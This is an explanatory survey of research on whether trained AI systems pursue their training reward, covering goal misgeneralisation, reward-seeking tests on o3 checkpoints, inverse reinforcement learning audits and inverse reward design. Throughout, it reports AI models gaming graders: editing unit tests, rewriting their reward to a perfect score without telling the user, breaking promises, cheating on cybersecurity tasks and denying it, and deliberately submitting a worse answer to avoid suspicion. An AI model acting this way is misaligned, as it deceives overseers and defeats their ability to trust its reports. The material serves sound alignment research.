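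Developers also have to choose *r* without seeing the true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to choose it. The set of possible rewards stays fixed during training, whereas a system that remained uncertain about what people want would keep updating its beliefs. Some trained policies entered situations that the reference policy never visited, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. The researchers excluded those trajectories from the reported returns and listed their frequency separately.

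## Does the trained system pursue the learned reward?

Developers compute a reward during training, and most stop computing it when they release the system. After that, any goal the system pursues must come from its parameters. Training may have given it the goal that the reward describes, or a different goal that happened to earn the same scores. The scaling experiments cannot settle which, since they measured policies' scores, not their goals. Here, a system pursues a goal if it adapts its behaviour to circumstances in whatever way brings the goal about. For example, a robot that pursues coffee delivery looks for another route when someone blocks the usual one.

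### What a reward does to a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the number used to train a system need not become the thing the system wants. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and do not have it plan with a model of the environment. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ after each attempt by

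Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here R is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return so far, and η sets the step size. The last factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Suppose the coffee robot is equally likely to take either route, so its average return is 6.645, and its only parameter is the log-odds of going round the rug. With η = 1, if the robot goes round, its return is 0.645 above average and the update raises the probability of going round from 50 to 58 percent. The update is the same if it crosses, because the return is then 0.645 below average and crossing becomes less likely. The robot's input at each step is its position. It never receives the returns of 7.29 and 6, which only determine the size and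 sign of the change to its parameter.

The update strengthens whatever part of the network produced the action. If the robot went round because it was keeping close to the wall, it will keep close to the wall more reliably afterwards. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network's thinking.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. To meet this definition, an agent trained with a reward for eating pizza would have to give up the pizza whenever it could get the reward some other way. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without an explicit representation of reward. Turner expects that policy-gradient training will not produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake. An update can strengthen only behaviour that occurs in training, so a robot that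 has never tampered with its score has never been reinforced for tampering.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that plan. A classical IRL system that infers a rug penalty and then searches for the best route uses the inferred reward every time it acts. A chatbot also uses a learned reward every time it answers if its developer samples several answers to each request and chooses one with a reward model. These systems pursue the learned reward, including its errors. Turner had in mind systems like a chatbot that answers directly from its trained policy.

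Another reply accepts Turner's account of the update but draws a different conclusion. Language models have read about reinforcement learning and can often work out how a task will be scored. If reasoning about what the grader will check raises a model's score, the update strengthens that reasoning, as it would anything else that raised the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect this to happen because tracking the grader earns reward in almost any environment, while a rule such as keeping close to the wall works in only a few. Whether approval becomes a goal then depends on what the network can already represent and what earns the most reward during training. Turner's argument means we cannot assume that approval will become a goal, but it does not make this unlikely for a model that knows it has a grader.

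Cheating on programming tests doesn't show whether a model pursues reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has learned an unintended way to pass the tests, but it might not try to get a high score in ways that don't involve passing them.

### Four goals with the same score

Suppose the coffee robot trains in the flat where a cat sleeps on the rug and the longer route runs along the wall. The person wants the robot to leave the cat alone, the learned reward penalises touching the rug, and the robot always takes the longer route. At least four goals would produce this behaviour, and they come apart only when something changes:

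| What the robot pursues | The cat moves to the route along the wall | Someone moves the rug, with the cat on it, to the wall | The scorer starts counting only speed, and the robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the cat alone (the intended goal) | Crosses the rug | Walks down the middle | Keeps to the wall |
| Keeping off the rug (the content of the inferred reward) | Keeps to the wall | Walks down the middle | Keeps to the wall |
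| Staying near the wall (a correlate) | Keeps to the wall | Walks over the rug | Keeps to the wall |
| A high score (the grader's approval) | Keeps to the wall | Walks down the middle | Crosses the rug |

We could not tell these robots apart using data from the original flat, however much we collected. A chatbot trained on human feedback could similarly have learned any of several goals. It might try to give true and useful answers, or answers that people like its raters would prefer, even where those preferences reflect the raters' weaknesses. It might have picked up something correlated with reward, as OpenAI's models did with goblins. Or it might predict what the scorer favours and supply that. Only this last kind of chatbot would change its answers if it learned something new about the scorer and nothing else changed.

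### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can learn to pursue something that only correlates with the intended goal, even when the reward contains no error. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. It still cleared the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

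This reward was exactly what the designers intended and did not have to be inferred from human behaviour, so perfect raters and a perfect reward model would not have helped. Højmark and colleagues give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. With the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head, the fault arose at an earlier step, in the reward model.

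The usual remedy is more varied training. If the coin appears in many places, running right stops earning the reward, and training weakens the tendency to do it. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against a model that pursues the grader's approval. Such a model does what the grader rewards in every task, however varied, so it scores as well as a model with the intended goal and training does not correct it.

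### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Telling those two models apart requires a change like the one in the table's last column. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found a way to make such a change. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information the model has absorbed and acts on.

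A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it seeks reward, but the evidence is incomplete. Two checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were given tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. They reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so some of the reward-seeking did not appear in their written reasoning. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also an imperfect test, because some models recognised that they were being tested and sided with the user, explaining that graders would reward that choice.

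The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each fictional world, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one world, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher marks to programs that use single quotation marks. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system responding to it, so the model being tested had no behaviour to copy.

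Teaching one preference at a time gave misleading results. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. In the final method, two authorities always disagree. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and that another authority prefers the alternative, while a second copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses *f*:

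gap = logit R(grader wants *f*) − logit R(other authority wants *f*)

R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, and logit means log-odds. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make it possible to compare a style that a model already uses almost always with one that it uses half the time. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or which of two ways to build a list.

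To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, and the unmodified model already leaned that way, so a change in the gap in the grader's favour between two versions of a model is better evidence than a gap measured in a single version.

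They then took four checkpoints from an o3 training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, and made 36 altered copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed it. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The increase varied in size, and was clear on the short exercises and on a task about keeping promises but uncertain on two other sets.

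The promise task also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding assignment without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
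|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint broke the promise less often in the second copy, where the leadership wanted the task finished, so in this task its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced the same rate in both copies, and a model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that unit tests would decide its score, made the promise and then used the tool. In a second task, which pressures the model to falsify figures in a regulatory report, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

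Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks with a reward for passing unit tests, and the model learned to edit the test files. On the short Python exercises, learning the grader's preferred way of building lists shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Redwood's staff had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed stronger reward-seeking than Kimi.

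The o3 figures come from one training run and don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because these checkpoints had no safety training. The tasks were short, and the researchers chose ten of the 14 sets partly because they expected ambiguous moral situations to make models think harder about grading. At the early checkpoint, both altered copies broke their promises much less often than the unaltered model, probably because training on so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. At the late checkpoint, the copy that learned that the grader rewards completion stayed close to the unaltered rate. The difference between the two copies is therefore more trustworthy than either rate. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in another model could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the documents were unsuitable.

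The experiment also doesn't show why the late checkpoint follows the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. In either case, the model would behave the same way as long as the grader can affect what happens to it. If the grader lost that power, a model that sought approval only as a means would no longer have a reason to satisfy the grader, while one that sought approval for its own sake might try to take control of the scoring.

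### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

The results for the cheating models suggest that rewarding one trick can strengthen something more general. Anthropic had examined this possibility in an earlier study of reward tampering, which used a series of training environments that allowed steadily more serious cheating to see whether a model that had learned small tricks would go on to alter its own reward. In one published example, a model rewrote its reward to always return a perfect 100 and did not tell the user.

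In 2025, Anthropic researchers returned to this question using programming environments from the company's real training process. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning on the programming tasks, where it learned to cheat. The model also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals, although no training reward was designed to produce either behaviour. Misbehaviour rose on all six of the researchers' evaluations at about the point when the model started cheating successfully in more than 2 percent of attempts. The baseline was a run on the same tasks with cheating discouraged.

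Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour. One was to stop the model from cheating, for instance by penalising it. Another was to make safety training more varied, since a model trained on ordinary chat prompts behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that blatant misbehaviour elsewhere almost disappeared, and that Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude. Strict instructions against cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse.

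Turner's account of the update offers a plausible explanation. If the instructions forbid cheating but cheating is rewarded, training strengthens whatever led the model to cheat, including its willingness to disregard instructions. If the instructions permit cheating, a model that cheats is still following them. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which inoculated models still generalised badly. The experiment also made cheating easier than usual, because the researchers supplied the hints and chose tasks that a model could cheat on. It shows that learned cheating can spread, but does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

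Cheating can also spread between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, with no teammates' work visible, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Approval therefore made a difference, but imitation must explain part of this behaviour, because agents that care only about approval should ignore a rejected cheat.

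### Do the newest models cheat less?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. They looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for answers. According to a Chinese report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

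Results published in December look much better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat in order to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large one that another team was still using. The same article gives more of the ranking:

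| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates can't be compared with the institute's, which came from different tasks and a different definition of cheating. Comparisons within the table are better evidence of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences between the models at the top are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a recent model that Gray Swan added in November, still cheated in 18.6 percent of runs.

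OpenAI also reports improvement. For its GPT-6 Astra safety overview, it replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits changes ranging from pretraining data selection to the grading used in reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that the company could have fixed its reward-hacking problems so quickly, since it released the two models less than two months apart and plausibly trained them in similar ways. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not fully published its methods, and Gray Swan's low rates for the later GPT-6.2 models are evidence against it, at least as far as behaviour goes.

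A model may avoid cheating because its goal is to do the task as intended, or because it pursues approval and predicts that the grader would notice and object. As models get better at predicting what graders check, those that pursue approval should also produce fewer visible cheats.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to have the intended goal or to seek approval, and then sees 20 runs without cheating. Assume that a model with the intended goal would cheat by mistake in 1 percent of runs. If a careless approval-seeker would cheat in 20 percent of runs, the observer's confidence that the model has the intended goal should rise from 50 to 99 percent. If a careful approval-seeker would be caught cheating in only 1 percent of runs, confidence should stay at 50 percent, and more runs of the same kind would not change it.

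Some models do track how their work will look to a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports. An early Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal signals that distinguished environments where cheating was easy from those where it was not, and these signals grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Neither example shows that the low rates in December came from concealment, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model that rarely cheats no longer takes its grader into account.

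Instructions can also change the form of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and checked every attempt. With an ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of attempts. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test equipment. Auditors who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

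Better detection addresses part of this problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without human inspection or another model's judgement. This makes the count of cheats more reliable, but a model that recognises a planted loophole can still decline to use it for either reason. To tell which reason applies, researchers have to change what the model expects the grader to reward while keeping the intended goal the same, as in the experiment with o3.

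### Rewards that come from people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns programmed checks. CoinRun's code supplied the coin agent's reward. The o3 checkpoints read about an automatic code grader, the models from Redwood and Anthropic learned to cheat on programming tasks that software scored, and the cheating rates come from tasks in which an agent can exploit the way software measures success. The results could be different with a reward model trained on human judgements, partly because its standards appear nowhere in the conversation, whereas a model can see fairly exactly what will count by reading a folder of unit tests.

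The most direct evidence about rewards inferred from people comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a language model about errors that RLHF reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to show other behaviours that the documents had described as favoured by reward models, though training had never reinforced them. Separately learned habits would not have extended to these new cases, so the model seems to have acquired a more general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers created this goal deliberately, as a test case for people trying to detect one. They showed that a language model can pursue high scores from a learned reward model, but left open whether ordinary RLHF produces such a goal.

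Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. The same model might rely on simple habits that please users in conversation, but reason explicitly about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. Such habits are enough to explain the flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins in later models, because an update can strengthen an agreeable tone or a playful image whether or not the model has a concept of a grader. The contrastive method could test directly whether flattery depends on what the model believes its raters reward. Researchers would teach one copy of a chatbot that its raters reward reassurance while its developers want candour, teach another copy the reverse, and compare how each responds to a user who is wrong.

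## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover a language model's goals?

Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, as Skalse and Abate note, and researchers can study a language model in the same way. IRL needs only the model's answers and those it gave before feedback training, whereas the experiment with o3 required further training on thousands of invented documents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the more common use of IRL in language-model training, which is to build a reward from human data rather than from the model's answers.

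### Working backwards from two models

The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers give the same prompts to the model before feedback training (the baseline) and after it.
2. They treat the trained model's answer to each prompt as the better one, as if a person had preferred it.
3. They fit a reward function that scores the trained answers above the baseline answers.
4. They test this extracted reward on new pairs, or train the baseline on it and check whether the result resembles the trained model.

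The method relies on the same formula as direct preference optimisation:

r(*x*, *y*) = τ ln(π_trained(*y* | *x*) / π_base(*y* | *x*)) + c(*x*)

As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes, the unknown c(*x*) does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the baseline answers a hostile prompt with an insult half the time and with a polite reply the other half, and after training it gives the insult 10 percent of the time. The inferred reward for the polite reply is then τ ln 9 higher than for the insult, or 0.22 higher if τ = 0.1.

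The formula is exact only if training reached its optimum. It also gives a reward for almost any two models, whatever made them differ. If a developer had taught the second model politeness by having it copy polite letters, without using any reward, the formula would still give a reward for politeness. An extracted reward therefore describes a change in behaviour, and a good fit does not show that the model pursues a goal. The reward also omits habits that both models share. If both flatter the user in 80 percent of answers, the ratio is 1 and the reward for flattery is zero.

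### A first attempt with toxic language

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what IRL should recover. They then fitted a linear function that scored each text from the baseline model's internal representation of it, with the largest penalty when a toxic text scored higher than a non-toxic one.

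The extracted rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. Training the baseline models on these rewards lowered toxicity about as much as the original reward had:

| Model | Toxicity probability before feedback training | After training on the original reward | After training on the extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
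| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original reward had barely changed that model's behaviour. In a separate run where feedback training had almost no effect on the smaller model, the extracted reward was no better than chance. Training on that reward raised the toxicity probability to 16.5 percent.

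Closer tests revealed differences between the extracted and original rewards. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, the smaller model's extracted reward recognised 99.2 percent of the non-toxic sentences but only half of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of about 75 percent. When the researchers reworded a polite notice about deleting an article, its original reward rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but its extracted reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62. When they removed an insult from a complaint, the original reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the extracted reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

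The fitting process produced 60 candidate rewards for the smaller model. Eight classified text about equally well, but some of these mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a task. But someone trying to identify the existing model's goals has no way to choose between the eight.

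### Concentrating on the reward's mistakes

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning from Failures* that some pairs are much more informative than others. Almost any plausible reward ranks a compliment above an insult, so that pair rules out few candidates. A pair that the current reward ranks wrongly, or scores almost equally, can rule out more. Their failure-aware method adds a correction to the ordinary reward, trained only on these more informative pairs with a stricter objective that pushes the two scores in each pair further apart. The method first treats the worst 20 percent of pairs as failures, then gradually reduces this share to zero. Another version uses true toxicity labels to find the failures.

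The researchers tested models with 135 to 410 million parameters and collected 20,000 pairs for each model family. They measured how well each extracted reward classified text, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also measured its distance from the original reward after removing differences in scale and zero point. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards are equivalent on the tested texts, and 2 means that they are exact opposites. These are the results for the maximum-entropy versions on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model:

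| Method | F1 score | Distance from the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The version without labels was the best classifier but the furthest from the reward used to train the model. Patel and colleagues write that it was the closest, but their own results show the opposite. The version with labels came closer, but an auditor investigating an unknown goal would not have such labels.

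A likely reason is that some near-ties are correct because the two answers deserve similar scores. If both answers to a prompt are harmless, the original reward scores them almost equally, but the method treats the near-tie as a mistake and pushes the scores apart. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can confuse ambiguity with error. They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, but a smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward.

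The method produced a more useful training reward than standard IRL. A 360-million-parameter model retrained on it gave toxic outputs about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent with the standard IRL reward and 4 percent with the original reward.

### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL, which estimates how probable each reward is instead of choosing one. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, start with a broad normal distribution over the weights, and update it with the Bradley-Terry formula in five rounds, each with new pairs. For toxicity, the average reward ranked 75 percent of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 percent for one with 8 billion. For helpfulness, it ranked about 73 percent correctly for both.

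On the smaller model, one round was about as accurate as five (76 percent compared with 75) but left a much larger set of plausible rewards. When the researchers trained the baseline model with the first round's reward, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward. As in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, accuracy on pairs poorly predicted how the trained policy behaved.

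The researchers measured the remaining uncertainty by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which fell from −196 to −897. This is an enormous reduction in volume, but if it were spread evenly across the 2,048 numbers the model uses to represent text, the standard deviation of each weight would have shrunk by only about 16 percent. A narrow distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward. With the short-sighted coffee carrier, more data only made the learner more confident in the wrong rug penalty.

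An auditor can still use the spread of the distribution to spot some scores that they shouldn't trust. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and compared the resulting outputs with ordinary ones. In 86 to 88 percent of random pairings, the output from the altered prompt had the more uncertain reward. An auditor using only toxicity scores would have picked it out 55 to 58 percent of the time. Uncertainty also rose with a text's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). This is almost unavoidable in a linear model, because unusual features multiply uncertain weights. High uncertainty therefore identifies unfamiliar texts, but an auditor relying on it can miss a familiar text with a wrong score.

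### Seven-billion-parameter models

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the linear reward with a neural network. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. Scoring that answer 2 points above each of the others gives it a probability of 65 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The method needs only samples of text, so an auditor does not need either model's output probabilities.

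The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on five reward models and tried to recover each one. The extracted rewards agreed with the originals on 84 to 88 percent of pairs, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. The top 10 percent of answers by each score overlapped by 89 to 93 percent, which is encouraging because optimisation favours high-scoring answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, new models trained on the extracted rewards won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the originally trained ones, where 50 percent would mean no overall preference.

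These are the closest matches so far, but matching a policy is limited evidence that a method has recovered the reward behind it. Direct preference optimisation, applied to the trained and baseline answers, came slightly closer, winning 49.6 percent of comparisons, while the new method won 48.1 percent. Beigi and colleagues accept this limit and aim to explain the change in behaviour rather than recover the exact training reward.

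They also split the extracted reward into recognisable features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each internal state as a combination of a few features. In a model that refused too many requests, they found 19 suspect features, including stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Penalising these features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. The repair is useful, but penalising refusal phrases would probably reduce refusals whatever their cause. The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to finding an unexpected one.

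### Different goals behind the same answers

All four studies compare the extracted reward with the reward used in training. Even a perfect match would not show that the model pursues that reward, since the CoinRun agent earned its reward in training without pursuing the coin. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for language models and says it is still unknown when a model's behaviour is enough to identify its reward.

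The extracted rewards also depend only on the text, so they cannot show whether a model's goal is politeness or the approval of a grader that rewards politeness. Distinguishing these goals requires a test like the one Højmark and colleagues ran on o3.

Knowing a language model's goal would not be enough to predict its behaviour in every new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always tries to maximise success. In the observed population, treatment A succeeds in 60 percent of cases and treatment B in 40 percent. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a particular level. Under one causal model that fits all the observations, A would succeed in 80 percent of these patients and B in 20 percent, while under another that also fits, A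 would succeed in 40 percent and B in 80 percent. An observer who knows the AI's goal but not which causal model it has learned cannot predict its choice.

Bellot and colleagues also proved conditions under which observations are enough to rule out some choices. This is generally easier if the new conditions were common in the observed data, so it helps to collect answers to varied prompts. The most useful prompts are those for which the candidate rewards favour different answers. To distinguish a reward for avoiding rude words from a reward for not insulting people, researchers could ask for an accurate quotation of someone else's insult or a cruel remark in polite language. But *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may depend on the evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reward inferred from its answers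 to test prompts will be a misleading account of its ordinary behaviour.

Changing the incentives can show whether a model pursues something for its own sake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run, but it could have been pursuing the key itself or only trying to get through the door. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model therefore pursued the key mainly as a means to an end, but also to some extent for its own sake.

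A wrong move can also come from a mistaken belief or a lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. If an agent walks away from the goal, the map can help show whether it was heading for something else or had misjudged the goal's position. The researchers argue that behavioural tests need this kind of internal evidence. An observer who can design the agent's environments can identify its goal from experiments alone if the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, but these conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

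Researchers can judge how far to trust an extraction method by testing it on models whose training rewards are known. A demanding test would use two models whose rewards agree on ordinary prompts but differ elsewhere. For example, one could learn to avoid swear words and the other to avoid insults, from data in which the two always occur together. If the method extracts the same reward from both models, an auditor cannot use it to determine which rule an unfamiliar model was trained on. Researchers could also try the method on the model that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained to exploit reward models' errors, to see whether it recovers that general aim or only specific habits.

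The largest model in the four studies had 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues leave models above 70 billion to future work. Outside auditors usually cannot make the comparison for commercial chatbots, because they have no access to the version from before feedback training.

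## Would a system that stays uncertain about its reward do better?

Most of the methods described so far pick one reward from the many that fit the feedback, then train a policy as if that reward were certainly correct. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a system that instead treats feedback as evidence about an unknown reward and acts on the whole range of possible rewards. Unlike the fixed set of rewards in robust optimisation, this range narrows as evidence arrives.

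Uncertainty about its reward changes what a system does only if the system is especially cautious about bad outcomes or can still find out more. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that a system that maximises expected return, and cannot learn more about its reward, behaves as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. If the coffee robot considers rug penalties of 0 and 6 equally likely, it takes the same route as a robot that is certain the penalty is 3.

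### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system act cautiously when it is uncertain about its reward. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

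Inverse reward design assumes only that Alice's reward was a good choice for the maps she had in mind. The better the behaviour that a written reward w̃ produces on those maps, judged by the true reward w, the more likely she is to write it:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ(w̃))

Both rewards are weighted sums of features, and w and w̃ list the weights. φ(w̃) lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, a robot trained on w̃ collects on average in the training maps. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with written rewards as the options. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the true reward after it has read Alice's:

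P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over all the rewards Alice could have written. No training map contains lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever she writes, and neither the exponential nor Z(w) depends on the lava weight. If the robot's initial belief about lava is independent of its beliefs about the other terrains, it learns about grass from Alice's reward, but its belief about lava doesn't change.

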